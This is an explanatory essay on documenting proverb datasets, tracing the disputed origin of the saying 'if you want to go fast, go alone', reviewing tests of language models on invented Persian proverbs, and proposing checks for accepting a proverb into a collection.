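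The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They have to name the largest public datasets, describe other kinds of data in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most material (for most companies, the top 10%). They don't have to list individual works, so if the website with the Kara booklet supplied enough material to be listed, readers would see its address but not which proverbs the developer took from it.

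| Document | What it describes | What it would miss about a proverb | What it would miss about an emotion label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How and why people made a dataset | The source of each saying, and any dispute about it | Each annotator's answer and the context they saw |
| Data statement | Whose language is in a dataset and who labelled it | Older sources and rival claims about origin | Who chose which label |
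| EU summary | The main sources of a model's training data | Usually, whether the proverb is there at all | The list of emotions, the annotators and their answers |

Even complete records of individual items wouldn't reveal that the collector interviewed only men, so the dataset as a whole needs a datasheet too. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) has models extract this kind of information from existing descriptions. This saves time, but a model can extract only what somebody wrote down.

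### The origin of "go far, go together"

Politicians like to quote the saying "If you want to go fast, go alone ..." Speakers usually call it an African proverb, as Gore (2007) did in *We need to go far, quickly*, his Nobel Peace Prize lecture. That label may be wrong, but a developer looking for African proverbs would find the saying within minutes.

Charles Doyle, a proverb scholar at the University of Georgia, collected earlier versions and posted them to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Doyle (2016), in *If you want to travel fast, travel alone*, begins with writers who were responding to a line by Rudyard Kipling, "He travels the fastest who travels alone." These are the main steps:

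| Year | Writer | Version | Whom the writer credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Cyrus McCormick | The person who "pulls with his team" travels fastest, or farthest | Kipling, for the line McCormick is answering |
| 1926 | Paul Popenoe | The lone traveller is fastest but "rarely travels farthest" | "A proverb", for the first half |
| 1956 | Allen Raymond | "He travels farthest who travels with friends" | Kipling, for the first half |
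| 1973 | John Brooks | "he travels farthest who has a companion" | George Washington, for the first half |
| 1993 | Breyten Breytenbach | "in the company of friends, you go farther" | Nobody |
| 2004 | Bill Hull | The modern wording | "the African proverb" |
| 2009 | David Jensen | The modern wording | An Afghan saying |

One word in the 1917 entry is uncertain. Doyle's post has "fastest", but in *Fast alone, far together*, the quotation researcher O'Toole (2018) copied out the version that Doyle and Wolfgang Mieder had published, and that copy has "farthest". If "fastest" is right, the earliest entry in Doyle's list to contrast fast with far is from 1926. O'Toole warned that the copy might contain scanning errors and corrected its page numbers two days later, so someone needs to check the wording in the 1917 magazine.

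Doyle's list is good evidence that English speakers had the idea long before anyone called it African. It is weaker evidence about the modern wording. Every version before 2004 is a statement about travellers, while Hull's is advice that begins "If you want to" and is already labelled African. Hull presumably got it from an earlier source, which Doyle's list doesn't identify. Breytenbach was also South African, so the chain isn't purely Anglo-American, although nothing in the quotation suggests an African source.

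In the March 2016 post, Doyle calls the African label "perhaps" spurious. A week earlier, replying to Lighter's (2016) question about the "old" proverb, Doyle called the saying probably Anglo-American and dated it to roughly the present century. Doyle added that people like to credit sayings to places with a reputation for wisdom, which makes the sayings seem more authoritative.

The best evidence for an African origin comes from Tanzania. In *If you want to go fast, go alone*, Popik quotes a version in a local language, with an English translation, from Lechion Peter Kimilike's 2008 book on poverty and the biblical Book of Proverbs. The translation is almost the same as the modern saying but has "walk with others" instead of "go together". Popik doesn't name the language. Sneed (2010) reports in *Review of Lechion Peter Kimilike, Poverty in the Book of Proverbs* that Kimilike grew up in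 a poor Tanzanian village.

Sneed complains that Kimilike uses African proverbs to give biblical ones meanings they don't have. This gives us reason to check Kimilike's interpretations, but hardly any to doubt that people say the proverb. The date is a bigger problem. Kimilike submitted the thesis *An African Perspective on Poverty Proverbs in the Book of Proverbs* (Kimilike, 2009) in 2006, still two years after Hull's book, and speakers of any language can translate a popular English saying. It would help to know when Kimilike first heard the saying and from whom.

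Joseph Healey, the American priest who runs African Proverbs, Sayings and Stories, is usually cited as the source for a similar proverb among the Luo of East Africa. The quotation website sayingsnquotes credits him with "Alone a youth runs fast, with an elder slow, but together they go far." Like the modern saying, it contrasts speed with distance, but its lesson is partly about respecting elders. The page is unsigned and gives no Luo wording, speaker or date, so it is much weaker evidence than a recording of a Luo speaker from the 1980s would be.

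Healey's own site, African Proverbs, Sayings and Stories, attributes the saying differently. Its *July 2022 African Proverb of the Month* (2022), by Elias Bushiri, assigns it to the Agaw of Ethiopia and Eritrea and to an unnamed language of Burkina Faso, but doesn't mention a speaker or an earlier source. An Agaw speaker should check the line it prints as Agaw. The site has both the excellent Kara record and this poor one, so a developer can't judge an item by the site it came from.

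Scholars whom NPR interviewed in 2016 couldn't identify the proverb's origin either. Imani Owens, a specialist in African-American literature, had never managed to find it. Johnnetta Cole, director of the Smithsonian's National Museum of African Art, believed the proverb was African but couldn't connect it with a particular people. Neal Lester, a humanities professor, said the proverb expressed a worldview that challenges Western individualism.

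Lester may be right about the worldview, but this doesn't help establish where the saying came from. It would fit African ideas about community if Africans coined it, but English speakers might also have coined it and called it African because it fitted those ideas. Older African sayings with a similar lesson don't help establish the origin either. The Illinois collection includes a Swahili proverb that a boat with only one person aboard can't sail near the wind, which is about travel and cooperation but doesn't contrast going fast with going far.

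### A completed record for a disputed saying

A developer could record all this as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "If you want to go fast, go alone" and "if you want to go far, go together"; also with "walk" or "travel" |
| Gist | Working with others may be slower, but people achieve more that way |
| Language of this wording | English |
| Earliest source found | Bill Hull, *Choose the Life*, 2004, page 107 |
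| Claimed origins | African in general, Rwandan, Luo, Agaw, Burkinabè, Swahili, Afghan |
| Evidence for an English-language origin | Similar English sayings from 1926 or earlier; no African source found from before 2004 |
| Evidence for an African origin | Kimilike's local-language version (2008); Luo parallel credited to Healey, without original wording or date; Hull already called it African |
| Evidence that doesn't decide | Its fit with communal values; the number of websites that call it African |
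| Status | Disputed |
| Label for users | "Modern saying, often called an African proverb; origin disputed" |
| Use in counts | Exclude from totals for any African people |
| What could settle it | A dated African recording or field note from before 2004; Hull's source; the 1917 magazine |
| Checked by | Name and date |

An origin can be "disputed" even when one side has better evidence. On current evidence, an English origin for the contrast seems more likely, because that side has dated examples. But people in Tanzania may have come up with it independently, and they may now use it as their own proverb whatever its history. If so, the saying deserves a second entry for its use in that Tanzanian language, linked to this one.

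The record also prevents the opposite mistake. According to sayingsnquotes, Mieder and Doyle "conclude" that the saying has a non-African lineage, but Doyle's own wording is less certain: "probably" and "perhaps". A dataset that replaced "African" with "American" would overstate the evidence in the same way.

### How copies come to look like evidence

A crawler would find far more pages that call the saying African than pages that discuss its origin. The Open University's *Proverbs and Famous Quotations* calls it an "African proverb" and gives no source. Maryknoll Magazine's *Embracing Synodality* (2022) does the same and mentions that Pope Francis sometimes quoted it. WIST's *African proverb* (2013), an entry on a quotation site, notes that the origin is disputed but files the saying under African proverbs. A program that kept the category but dropped the note would record the saying as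 African, with no sign that its origin is disputed.

Repetition can also make one source look like several. Katakata's *Proverb of the Month* seems to reproduce the "Agaw" entry, which would make the two pages one source. Meigen School's *25 Swahili Proverbs That Carry the Wisdom of East Africa* prints the saying in Swahili as a Swahili proverb, also without a source. Bushiri's page words the Swahili differently and presents it as a translation. A developer who collected both Swahili versions could easily conclude that they are traditional variants of the same proverb.

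AI systems can add to the confusion. In February 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala and Letlhokwa George Mpedi described a system trained on 3,375 African proverbs that produced 100 new ones. Their United Nations University article, *From 3,375 Proverbs to 100 New Ones*, says the results "sounded unmistakably African". To show how communal the proverbs are, it quotes the "go far" saying with "walk alone" and "walk together" instead of "go alone" and "go together".

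Marwala and Mpedi don't make clear whether that line was one of the 3,375 training proverbs or one of the 100 generated ones. If it was in the training data, the collection counted a disputed saying as African. If the system generated it, at least one of the "new" proverbs was an old one with two words changed. Another of their examples, about a hunter who goes after two animals and returns hungry, closely resembles the European warning that a person who chases two hares catches neither. The article doesn't name the dataset or the model, so readers can't check where either line came from.

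The article does not report two tests that the experimenters could have run. They could have compared each of the 100 outputs with the training data and with published collections, then listed the close matches. They could also have asked speakers of particular African languages whether the new lines sounded as if they came from their own culture.

Marwala and Mpedi also see the frequent "He who" and "If you" patterns as signs of an African worldview that emphasises consequences. The patterns could equally come from the English translators, since "He who" is a standard way to make an English sentence sound like a proverb. Comparing the translations with the originals would help to decide between these explanations. Marwala and Mpedi warn against extracting African wisdom without context, consent or any return to its owners, and an item record would supply the missing context.

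Later developers may treat a United Nations website as a reliable source and collect the machine-made lines as African proverbs. Hohensinner and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, where one model trains on another's output and the unknown sources behind that output add a second layer of uncertainty.

### Testing models on invented Persian sayings

*FFE-Hallu* tested whether six models from 2025 could pick out invented proverbs, using 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some were real sayings with one word changed, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", where Persian speakers say "moon". Others reversed a real saying's meaning, such as one claiming that a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy. GPT-4o drafted the rest, which imitated the structure of Persian proverbs or mentioned Persian customs and historical figures. Native speakers checked that none of the 200 appeared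 in dictionaries or in normal use.

In two further tests, models had to give a real Persian saying for each of 200 meanings and a Persian equivalent for each of 200 English sayings. Native speakers marked the answers.

| Model | Fake sayings accepted as real (%) | Made-up or literal answers when given a meaning (%) | Made-up or literal answers when given an English saying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
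| Qwen3-235B | 20.8 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.3 | 39.5 | 76.0 |

A model that was good at rejecting fake proverbs could still make them up. Qwen was among the best at rejecting fakes but by far the worst at producing real sayings. Claude made up relatively few but accepted most of the fakes written by others. The last two columns include word-for-word translations and other literal phrases, so they overstate how many new "proverbs" the models made up.

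The first column averages two versions of the question, one asking whether a saying was real and one asking whether it was fake. The wording made a large difference, with DeepSeek-V3 accepting 3.5% of the fakes on one version and 63% on the other. The paper's appendix swaps the names of the two versions, so it is safer to rely on the averages. A model with no ability in Persian that always answered "no" would average 50%, because it would be wrong every time on one version and right every time on the other.

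This test also contained no real sayings. A model that called everything fake would get a perfect score but would also reject every genuine Kara proverb it had never seen. To find out whether a model is useful as a filter, researchers would have to test it on a mix of real and fake sayings, including rare real ones, and report how often it accepts fakes and how often it rejects real sayings. All six models are now old, and stronger ones may do much better, but their scores would also be hard to interpret if the test still contained no real sayings.

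Web search didn't solve the problem. When marking the answers with access to search, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human markers 65% to 79% of the time and GPT-4.1 58% to 76%, depending on the task and on which model had written the answers. Search is also likely to help less with a saying like "go far", where most results repeat the same unsupported label.

### Rules for accepting a proverb

A written rule makes it harder for a collector to judge unfamiliar sayings more strictly than favourites. The five checks below are simple enough to apply consistently. The last two columns show the results for the "go far" saying, judged as an African proverb, and for Kara proverb 29.

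| Check | An item passes if | "Go far" | Kara 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named community | The record gives a people, a language and a place | Fail | Pass |
| Early source | A dated text or recording comes from before the saying became popular online | Fail | Fail |
| Independent speakers | Three people from different families know it and learned it from other speakers | Not yet tested | Fail: one named speaker |
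| Marked translation | The record identifies the original wording and the translator | Fail | Pass |
| Machine-written text | The record states whether a person or a model wrote each part | Pass for the 2004 wording | Pass |

A developer could accept an item as a community's proverb if it passes the checks on community, translation and machine-written text, and has either an early source or three independent speakers. "Go far" fails this test. Kara 29 needs two more speakers, and until they are found its record should be labelled "one speaker". Failing items can stay in the collection if their status is recorded, but the developer shouldn't count them as evidence about the community or use them to teach a model what people in that community say.

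The rule needs some care when applied to speakers. If an interviewer reads out the "go far" proverb and asks whether people know it, almost anyone with a phone may say yes. It is better to ask first for sayings about travelling alone or with others, then ask where each person learned them. Three cousins who learned a proverb from the same grandmother count as one source, as do three people who read it on the same poster.

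Early written sources are often missing because many communities passed on their proverbs only in speech. The people who wrote them down were often missionaries or colonial officials, so if a developer required an early text, the dataset would consist largely of proverbs those outsiders liked. Doyle's search has a related limitation, since printed English is much easier to search than anything people said in Luo in 1950. The lack of an early African source is therefore only weak evidence that the "go far" saying is not African.

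Cloth and personal names can also provide evidence of a proverb. East African women wear printed cloths called khangas, which have often carried Swahili sayings since the early twentieth century. According to African Proverbs, Sayings and Stories, each cloth has a design number that gives a rough date, so a museum's collection could show that people knew a saying decades before it reached a website. Among the Ovimbundu of Angola, the name Simbovala is a shortened proverb about death, so an old baptism register that lists the name would be evidence of the proverb.

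Borrowed words can also help date a saying. *Wealth and Poverty*, a chapter of Kamba proverbs from Kenya, includes one that calls a poor calf a teacher. The word for teacher, *mwalimũ*, entered the language only after 1900, so this wording can't be older than that. The entry also dates the proverb's coinage to after independence in 1963, which contradicts its report that the proverb has appeared in publications since the 1910s. A program could catch conflicts like this if the dates were in their own fields.

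Checking everything would take a long time. For 2,000 Akan proverbs, spending ten minutes per proverb with each of three speakers would take 1,000 hours, and spending half an hour looking for an early source for each proverb would take another 1,000. The checks on community, translation and machine-written text take much less time if collectors fill in the fields as they go. Filling them in afterwards can be impossible, because nobody remembers which gists a model drafted.

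A developer with less money could run the full checks on a random sample of 200 proverbs. If 20 failed, somewhere between about 130 and 300 of the 2,000 would probably fail, and the developer should report that range in the datasheet. This gives users a fair idea of the collection's quality but doesn't identify the bad items outside the sample. The developer should therefore fully check every proverb that will guide a model's behaviour and any saying attributed to two or more peoples.
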